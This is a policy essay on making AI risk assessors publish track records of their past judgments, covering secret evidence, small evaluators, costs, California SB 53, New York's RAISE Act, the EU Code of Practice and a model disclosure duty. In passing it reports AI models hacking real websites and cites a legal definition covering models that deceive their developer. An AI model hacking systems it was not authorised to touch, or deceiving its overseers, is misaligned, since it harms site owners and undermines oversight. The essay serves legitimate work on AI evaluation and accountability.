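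Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee.

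Byrne is right that White's stated reason applies mainly to publication. But committees can leak, and a regulator with secure systems and technical staff would be a safer recipient. The regulator could read the evidence and publish only its ruling on whether each past judgment held up, was wrong at the time, or was reasonable but made outdated by later events. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted reports and give the full versions to boards and, in some cases, regulators.

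Secrecy can also affect how a past judgment is scored. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes the confidential version of Anthropic's August report, which was less confident about research speed than the public version. A record based on the public wording would have scored the more confident judgment.

An assessor could commit to its private wording without revealing it by publishing a cryptographic hash of the document. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and changing even one word produces a different code. When the assessor later released the document, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the wording hadn't changed. The assessor would need to add some random text before computing the code, because otherwise an outsider could compute the codes for "low", "very low" and other likely verdicts and see which one matched.

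Delaying publication would address many of the commercial objections. Rating agencies may wait a year or more before publishing rating actions, and a similar delay would make an estimate of one company's research speed much less useful to its rivals. A description of a training method might stay useful to them for longer, but readers do not need it to score the estimate.

### Findings that could help an attacker

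Time is less help with dangerous information. A software flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has repaired it, whereas a method for making a pathogen may be dangerous indefinitely. The parts of an entry therefore need different treatment:

| Part of the entry | Who could see it, and when |
|---|---|
| The original judgment, its date and the model version | Everyone at once, or on release if the model is still secret |
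| Whether the judgment turned out to be wrong | Everyone, after the developer has fixed any open weakness |
| How many tests the assessor ran, and how many the model passed | Everyone, as totals |
| The prompt or technique that exposed a software flaw | Everyone, after repair |
| The prompt or technique that produced help with a weapon | A regulator or cleared reviewer only |
| Full transcripts and logs | A regulator or cleared reviewer, with harmless extracts for everyone |

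The second row matters because an assessor that announces it was wrong about a product's safeguards can alert attackers that there is a way past them. The Next Web's account of Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters shows the value of waiting. The gap ended in April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it in August, when contractors could no longer exploit it. A rule that allows such a delay would need a deadline, or a developer could postpone an embarrassing entry by never finishing the repair.

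Anthropic has also published a correction about hacking that consists mostly of counts. In July it disclosed the three incidents in which its models had hacked real websites. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic discovered a set that its original search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. An assessor can correct a track record with figures like these without giving an attacker anything to copy. The episode also suggests that preparing for outside scrutiny can expose errors before the outsiders have read anything.

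Publishing only totals protects secrets poorly when there are few cases. If an assessor judged the biological risks of three models in a year and reported one error, readers might easily guess which model it was. Combining results from several years would hide the model but delay the report of the error. Combining results from several assessors would be quicker, but readers could no longer tell who had made the mistake, so the figures would not serve as a track record. For a handful of dangerous cases, a regulator would have to judge the assessor in private and publish only whether it was still satisfied with the assessor's work.

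Someone must also store the evidence safely until it is time to check the judgment. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved can see information about unreleased models, and they discuss it using codenames. A colleague who compiled METR's track record might therefore not be allowed to read some entries.

Small organisations are also targets. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If assessors had to keep old transcripts for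 years, a successful attacker could steal more. Assessors could leave the transcripts with the developer and keep only a hash, which would reveal any alteration. But a hash cannot restore a file that the developer has deleted, so a regulator would be better placed to hold evidence that might embarrass the developer.

### New and small assessors

Published error rates could easily mislead readers about new evaluators. Suppose two assessors are equally good, and each judgment has a 10% chance of being wrong. The established one has made 40 judgments, of which 4 were wrong. The newcomer has made only three. The chance that at least one of those is wrong is

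1 − 0.9³ = 0.27.

About 27% of such newcomers would start with a published error rate of 33% or worse. The other 73% would start with a perfect record and look better than the established assessor, which would be just as unjustified.

A compiler could withhold percentages until an assessor had made perhaps 20 judgments. Another method is to calculate every rate as if the assessor had made ten extra judgments with the field's usual error rate, here assumed to be 10%:

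| Assessor | Raw error rate | Adjusted error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Established, 4 wrong out of 40 | 10% | 5 / 50 = 10% |
| Newcomer, 1 wrong out of 3 | 33% | 2 / 13 = 15% |
| Newcomer, none wrong out of 3 | 0% | 1 / 13 = 8% |

The adjustment matters less as an assessor's own results accumulate. It would need a sensible estimate of the usual error rate, which nobody has for AI assessors. Publishing individual entries without rates would therefore be safer for the first few years.

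A public record could also help newcomers, since an unknown evaluator has little else to show a regulator or an insurer. It could start building one without any developer's permission by publishing forecasts about models that anyone can download or test. But accurate newcomers probably wouldn't win much business, judging by the bond market, where issuers mostly stayed with the rating agencies they already used.

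Many small evaluators also lack control over the tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running the models. Across the African projects, evaluators that designed a test but did not control the computing power, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent.

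If a track record credited only the organisations that issued the final judgment, the Kenyan institute would gain little from its work. Recording who designed each task, ran it and interpreted the results would give the institute credit for its part and show who was responsible for an error. But it would not give the institute the means to repeat the test a year later, and an assessor that cannot repeat its tests depends on others to find out whether it was right.

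### The work involved

METR's November assessment gives an idea of how much staff time a thorough check takes. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews. That is around 27 person-weeks, or more than half a working year for one person.

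Keeping a record should take much less. As a rough estimate, suppose an evaluator makes 20 judgments a year. It spends half a day recording each one, a day checking the outcome of each of the 15 that are easiest to check, and ten days clearing the entries with developers, for a total of 35 working days. The other five judgments can be settled only by retesting, and the time that takes depends almost entirely on how thorough the retests are. The table uses a 230-day working year and compares an evaluator with 27 technical staff, the number on METR's website, with one that has five.

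| What happens to the five hard cases | Working days a year | Share of 27 people's time | Share of 5 people's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed as unresolved | 35 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Retested in two person-weeks each | 85 | 1.4% | 7% |
| Studied as thoroughly as METR's November assessment | About 720 | 12% | 63% |

A five-person group would probably make fewer than 20 judgments, but even a few deep retests could occupy most of its staff. A manageable requirement would therefore have every assessor record its judgments and look up outcomes that are already available, but leave expensive retests to someone with a separate budget. If small assessors had to pay for their own retests, they would have a reason to avoid making the judgments that most need checking.

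The estimate leaves out legal work. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring and negotiating the agreements for its May pilot with four developers. Each agreement would now also have to cover whether the evaluator may retest an old model and publish the result. A standard clause, set by law or a common contract, would spare small evaluators from negotiating this separately with every company.

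The burden of publishing is minor for a large developer. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and a list of how the February judgments held up would add only a few more. Anthropic's staff had to revisit those judgments anyway to write the new report, whereas an outsider would have to read both documents and look for changes.

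Developers could also pay for retests, but METR refuses even donations from employees of the leading AI companies. A public body could run a fund that developers pay into, so that evaluators wouldn't have to ask the companies they judge for money. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators who work inside companies, including how to fund them.

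### Candour, access and lawsuits

METR's own account of its May pilot is the clearest evidence that evaluators hold back to stay on good terms with developers. METR says its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the process and which redactions it disputed. In some cases it refrained from making an unflattering claim. The pilot also included a "silent exit option", apparently a way for a company to leave without publicity.

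Silent exits would bias a track record in the same way as vetoes. If the companies with the worst results left, the evaluator's published judgments would cover only those that stayed, and readers would not know that any had left. An evaluator could publish the number of exits without naming the companies, though with only four or five participants, readers might guess which ones left.

Other parts of the pilot gave developers less influence. METR wrote a private report for each company and let the company approve the release of its non-public evidence, but METR kept control of the text. It sent participants a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date, as notice rather than for approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The same arrangement would suit a track record, because developers could point out factual errors but not block an entry.

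Evaluators have not always lost access for criticising a developer. Five months after METR criticised the argument in Anthropic's February report, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. But METR's reviews in May, October and November all agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict, so they don't show how a developer would treat an evaluator that called the risk high.

Developers still grant access voluntarily, even to governments. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing. This shows that a developer can leave an assessor with nothing to judge, though it is not evidence of retaliation. A retest is even easier to refuse, because the product is already on sale and a bad result would embarrass both the developer and the assessor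 that approved it. Evaluators should therefore secure the right to a retest before they make the first judgment.

A legal duty to publish could make it easier for assessors to be candid about their mistakes. A developer has less reason to punish an assessor for publishing an awkward correction if the law required it, particularly if any replacement would have to do the same. This protection would disappear if developers could choose assessors from a country without the duty.

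The risk of lawsuits is harder to assess, because there is little direct evidence from AI evaluators. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people who probe models risk legal threats and loss of access. That research concerns testing models rather than publishing past mistakes. Someone harmed by an AI system could use a published entry of "wrong at the time" to argue that the assessor had been negligent. If lawyers expected this, they would advise assessors to write vaguer judgments and dispute every correction. The big rating agencies reacted similarly to new liability by refusing to let their ratings appear in offering documents.

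Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would legally protect people who follow established good practice, though Brundage and colleagues want to avoid leaving victims without a remedy. A legislature could apply this idea to track records by barring courts from treating a prompt correction as an admission of negligence, while still letting victims sue over the original assessment. An assessor that had ignored obvious evidence would remain liable, but admitting the mistake would not make its position worse.

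## What the law asks now, and what a duty to publish would contain

California, New York and the European Union do not require AI assessors to report how their earlier judgments turned out. Their rules bind developers, not outside evaluators, and mainly concern new models. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because developers that sign it must give a regulator most of the material needed for such a report.

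### What the current rules require

California's SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The summary must include the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of models they use internally, normally every three months.

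The law does not require developers to revisit their earlier assessments, but two provisions would help anyone who wanted to. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so outsiders can see when a threshold has changed. A developer that redacts a document must keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption roughly separates judgments that were wrong at the time from those that later events proved wrong, but the law uses it only to decide who has broken the rules. A developer that later finds a reasonable statement was mistaken has no duty to correct it.

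Incident reports could supply some of the outcomes for a track record. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, as well as models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its bioweapon filters would probably not qualify, because the company found no clear misuse. A developer could therefore comply with the law without disclosing an error like this one, the clearest known in a 2026 risk rating.

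New York lawmakers copied most of these provisions in the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, which large developers pay for. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) lists the department's power to make rules among the main differences from California's law.

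The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore try to make developers report how their earlier assessments held up, without a new law. Extending the requirement to outside evaluators would be harder, because the Act's duties apply to developers.

In the EU, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary. Companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the guide *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Those that sign the Code agree to do several things that a compiler would find useful:

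- They estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must justify it.
- Before releasing a model, they tell the AI Office, the regulator that oversees these models, why its risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion.
- If something does undermine it, they update their report and explain what changed and why.
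- They keep detailed descriptions of their tests and results for at least ten years after the model's release.

Under the Code, one failed judgment can affect others. A developer can skip some duties for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one it judged acceptable. If the earlier model loses that status, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or do the work it skipped.

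The Code is also the only one of these texts to mention past accuracy. It requires developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments, and gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example of what to take into account. A developer would need a track record to do this properly, but the Code doesn't require anyone to compile one. It also sets qualifications for outside evaluators, such as expertise and good information security, but these don't include the accuracy of their previous judgments.

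Most of this material goes to the AI Office. The public gets summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce risk. The Office could still score the timeline estimates itself as the dates pass. It is part of the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

Developers' own safety frameworks do not fill the gap. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine elements that many of them share, including thresholds, the timing of tests and procedures for updating the policy, but a review of earlier judgments is not on the list. Anthropic's August report did revise ratings from February, but the company decided which changes to explain and how.

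Federal law could override any state duty to publish. Davis Polk notes that a December 2025 executive order raised the prospect of lawsuits against states over "the most onerous and excessive" AI laws. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress that would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, so a regulator would need a penalty other than withdrawing a licence for an evaluator that failed to publish its record.

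### Whether good assessors would publish anyway

A law would add little if competition already made assessors publish. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) showed why competition might do this. In their models, a seller knows more than buyers about what is for sale, and buyers assume that a seller who stays silent has something to hide, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing.

Suppose five assessors have been right in 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of their judgments. Readers know these rates but not which assessor has which, so they expect the average from any assessor who doesn't publish a record.

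| Still silent | What readers expect of them | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70% | 90 and 80 |
| 70, 60, 50 | 60% | 70 |
| 60, 50 | 55% | 60 |
| 50 | 50% | Nobody |

At the end, readers know all five records, even though the worst assessor has published nothing.

This works only if publishing does assessors little harm. Suppose it hurts an assessor as much as losing 12 points of apparent accuracy, perhaps because of legal fees or strained relations with a developer. The assessors with 90% and 80% accuracy still publish, and readers then expect 60% from the rest. The assessor with 70% would gain only 10 points by publishing, so it stays silent, and readers overestimate the worst assessor's accuracy at 60%.

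Readers must also know that a silent assessor has a record to publish. If five newcomers join that have no record yet but will turn out to be right 70% of the time, readers will expect about 66% from anyone silent, so the assessors with 60% and 50% will look better by staying silent. Many AI evaluators are new, and even an established one may be silent because the outcomes are not known yet or because a developer has blocked publication. After Anthropic disclosed its filter gap, no rival published anything comparable, and readers could not tell whether the rivals had no gap, had not looked for one, or had found one and not disclosed it.

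Even assessors that publish may be hard to compare. The argument depends on a common measure, but rating agencies that published voluntarily chose different ones, and AI assessors would have at least as much freedom. It also depends on readers acting on what they learn, which bond issuers mostly failed to do. The assumption that assessors can't simply invent a good record holds fairly well, because SB 53 penalises large developers for misleading claims about catastrophic risk and outsiders can check some results themselves.

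Existing evaluation reports suggest that leaving out information has few consequences. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine kinds of context, from 0 if the report gave none to 2 if it gave a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. The lowest score, 0.15, was for how the developer had chosen and paid the evaluators. Only 3 of the 20 reports described the evaluators' background, which includes their experience of earlier evaluations.

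An evaluator with no conflict of interest could have said so in a sentence and looked better than its rivals. Most did not, presumably because few readers would have noticed. The scores may now be out of date, since METR disclosed a good deal about its terms with Anthropic in its 2026 reviews. But the scores are still a bad sign for the theory, because publishing a list of one's mistakes is much harder than adding a sentence about funding.

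Scores also varied within one company, from 0.56 to 1.44 across four Google DeepMind documents, so even a company willing to publish may do so inconsistently without a set format.

A milder law could require each assessor to state whether it keeps a track record, whether it has published all of it and, if not, why. An assessor could still refuse to publish, but readers could distinguish it from one that had nothing to report. This would cost almost nothing and would test whether readers care about track records. However, it would not produce comparable records, and assessors could all give the same excuse, such as confidentiality.

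### A model duty, clause by clause

A full duty to publish needs rules that cover a judgment from the day an assessor makes it to the day someone decides whether it was right. The periods and numbers below are starting points that lawmakers could adjust.

1. The duty covers large developers, as SB 53 defines them, and any outside assessor to which they give non-public access. It binds the assessors themselves, as the rules for rating agencies do. Each developer must also list everyone it gave such access, so readers can see when an assessment ended without a published judgment. California could not bind Britain's AI Security Institute, but it could make the developer list the institute's work.

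2. Assessors register their judgments before the outcome is known. A developer registers one for every threshold in its framework and every major risk it rates, so it can't pick the easy ones. An outside assessor registers each conclusion it delivers to a developer, including a confidential one. The entry gives the exact wording, the model version, a probability or range, a deadline and the evidence that would show the judgment was wrong. This deals with vague verdicts, and with cases such as Anthropic's August report, whose public version sounded surer than the confidential one.

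3. The definition of success stays fixed. If a developer rewords a threshold, the assessor scores the old judgment by the old wording and opens a new entry for the new one. Without this rule, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons could move between two reports while the record showed "not met" in both.

4. Retired models stay in the count for two years after the judgment, and the developer keeps a working copy of each for retests. Otherwise an assessor could improve its record as a rating agency can, by dropping cases before anyone knows the result. The EU Code's ten-year rule would not be enough, because it covers documents about a model's tests and safeguards and not the model itself.

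5. The assessor proposes a verdict, and an independent panel settles disputes. A developer, another assessor or the regulator could object, and the panel would publish its reasons. Its members could not work for either side. This limits the generosity of people who grade their own predictions. Where the evidence is unclear, the panel could order what Brundage and colleagues call re-performance, in which a separate auditor with the same access repeats the work.

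6. Raw numbers appear beside every percentage, and assessors with fewer than 20 judgments publish no percentages at all. This rules out the bare percentages that GAO found at some rating agencies, and it protects evaluators that have made only a few judgments.

7. An assessor may delay the details of an entry but not the fact that it exists. It could withhold commercial details for up to a year and an open weakness until the developer has repaired it, with a final deadline for both. Methods that would help someone make a weapon would go only to the regulator. This prevents a developer from using confidentiality to make a whole judgment disappear.

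8. Penalties apply to missing, late or altered entries, but not to honest errors. If being wrong led to a fine, assessors would have another reason to warn about everything or decline difficult cases.

The seventh clause has a partial precedent in the Code, which limits how long a developer can delay publication of some outside evaluators' findings. The limit is normally 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, but it can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

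The third clause would be easier to apply if developers wrote thresholds with fixed baselines. METR quotes an OpenAI threshold that is based on how much a model helps a novice create a biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021, so someone checking the judgment in 2028 would not have to argue about which later tools to count. Microsoft's comparable threshold refers to "meaningful uplift", and the passage METR quotes sets no date for the comparison.

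The published summary could follow the SEC's method and put every judgment into exactly one category. In this invented example, an assessor has made 20:

| Outcome after two years | Judgments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and held | 9 | 45% |
| Wrong at the time | 2 | 10% |
| Reasonable, but overtaken by new methods or evidence | 1 | 5% |
| Nobody checked | 6 | 30% |
| Nobody could check, because access ended or the model was lost | 2 | 10% |

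The assessor was found wrong in 2 of 20 cases, but only 12 of the 20 were checked, so its error rate among checked cases was 2 in 12. Publishing only the 2-in-20 figure would count the eight unchecked cases as correct. The last row also shows how often developers failed to keep the material needed for a check.

Anthropic's February rating for known weapons shows how the duty might work. The company would have registered "very low" and the evidence that could count against it, such as an audit that found a platform with its filters off. In August, the entry would have changed to "wrong at the time", with a note that the company had found no clear misuse. Anthropic would have faced no penalty for the error, but it would have faced one for leaving the entry unchanged.

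The second clause would be the hardest to enforce, because an assessor could register tests that it was sure to pass. The regulator could reject trivial tests, but it would need staff who knew which tests were hard. The regulator could also invite other evaluators to propose a test before the assessor issued its judgment. That would help with judgments about capabilities and safeguards, but it would do little for an overall estimate of catastrophic risk, which could be recorded but seldom meaningfully scored.

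Penalties should also differ in size between developers and evaluators. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue might prefer a $3 million fine, which is 0.006% of that revenue, to publishing an embarrassing entry. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, or charged for each day the entry is missing, would work better. A $1 million fine could close a five-person evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors facing liability out of proportion to their fees may turn down the highest-risk systems. For small evaluators, a public notice that an entry is missing, followed by a modest fine, would probably be enough.

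The Code offers a precedent for legally protecting corrections made promptly, because its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Other ways to hold assessors to account

The least demanding alternative is the audit card that Staufer and colleagues propose, a standard form published with each evaluation. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They based this list on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The card also covers when the evaluation will become obsolete, whether anyone will repeat it, and how readers can request corrections.

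A card shows whether a report is complete, but not whether its conclusion is right. Its entry for the evaluators' track record covers their experience of conducting evaluations, which doesn't show whether their past judgments were correct. But a card contains much of what the second clause would require on the day of the assessment, so adopting only cards would still make it much easier to compile a record later.

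Accreditation checks assessors before they start work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. Governments could require accredited organisations for certain contracts. This would keep out clearly unqualified assessors. It would also help newcomers more than relying on track records would, because they could qualify without past work to show.

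However, credentials are only indirect evidence of good judgment. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications for testing teams include a PhD or three years' relevant work, but two people with these qualifications may make opposite predictions. Accreditation would be more informative if assessors had to renew it and the accrediting body read their past judgments each time.

Inspection is the strongest alternative to publishing track records, because inspectors can examine the reasoning behind an estimate of catastrophic risk immediately, whereas a track record might never have an outcome to score. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors". To keep it independent, they would fund it from diverse sources, let several governments appoint board members and include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors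 and insurers to pay for separate public assessments of audit quality.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. The best evidence on its effects comes from foreign companies listed in the US, because some governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

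Auditors may have issued the extra warnings out of caution, as rating agencies may have done after Dodd-Frank. Caution is less likely to explain the fall in signs of manipulation, so inspection probably did improve the audits. However, countries that blocked inspectors may have differed in other ways. The evidence may also not carry over to AI assessors, who often have to predict, whereas auditors check accounts that already exist.

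The PCAOB's published findings make it hard to tell whether audits are getting better. The board found serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, but it selects many of them because they look risky. The figures therefore don't give the rate for all audits, and a change from year to year may reflect which audits the board chose. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to fix problems, but it prevents clients from seeing which firms had them.

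Firms can also game inspections. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and revised their work before the inspections. A body that inspects AI assessors would need to choose cases without warning and restrict its staff from moving straight to the organisations they inspect.

Even an honest inspector may reward practices that don't improve results. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method for reviewing both how an organisation develops an AI system and what the system does. They tried it on a tool that labels business documents and another that allocates housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. They found early signs that the method was useful, but they did not try to show that a better process causes better results,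 which would take long studies across many fields.

Inspectors of AI assessors have the same problem. They might require longer reports, more reviewers and more tests without knowing which of these makes a judgment more likely to be right. Track records could help them find out by letting them compare how well the judgments of assessors using different methods held up. Collecting enough cases would take years, but without outcomes the inspectors could only assume that their standards worked.

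Giving the record to a regulator confidentially, instead of publishing it, would avoid most of the problems with secret evidence and small numbers. California and New York will already receive confidential summaries about internal models, so adding a page on how earlier summaries held up would be a small change. The EU's AI Office has even more information to draw on.

The main risk of letting a regulator keep the files private is that outsiders wouldn't know if it did nothing. The SEC took years to make rating agencies' figures comparable, even though they were public. The regulator could reduce this risk by publishing how many judgments it had reviewed, how many were wrong at the time and what it did about them. Outsiders could then judge the regulator's work, but not any particular assessor's.
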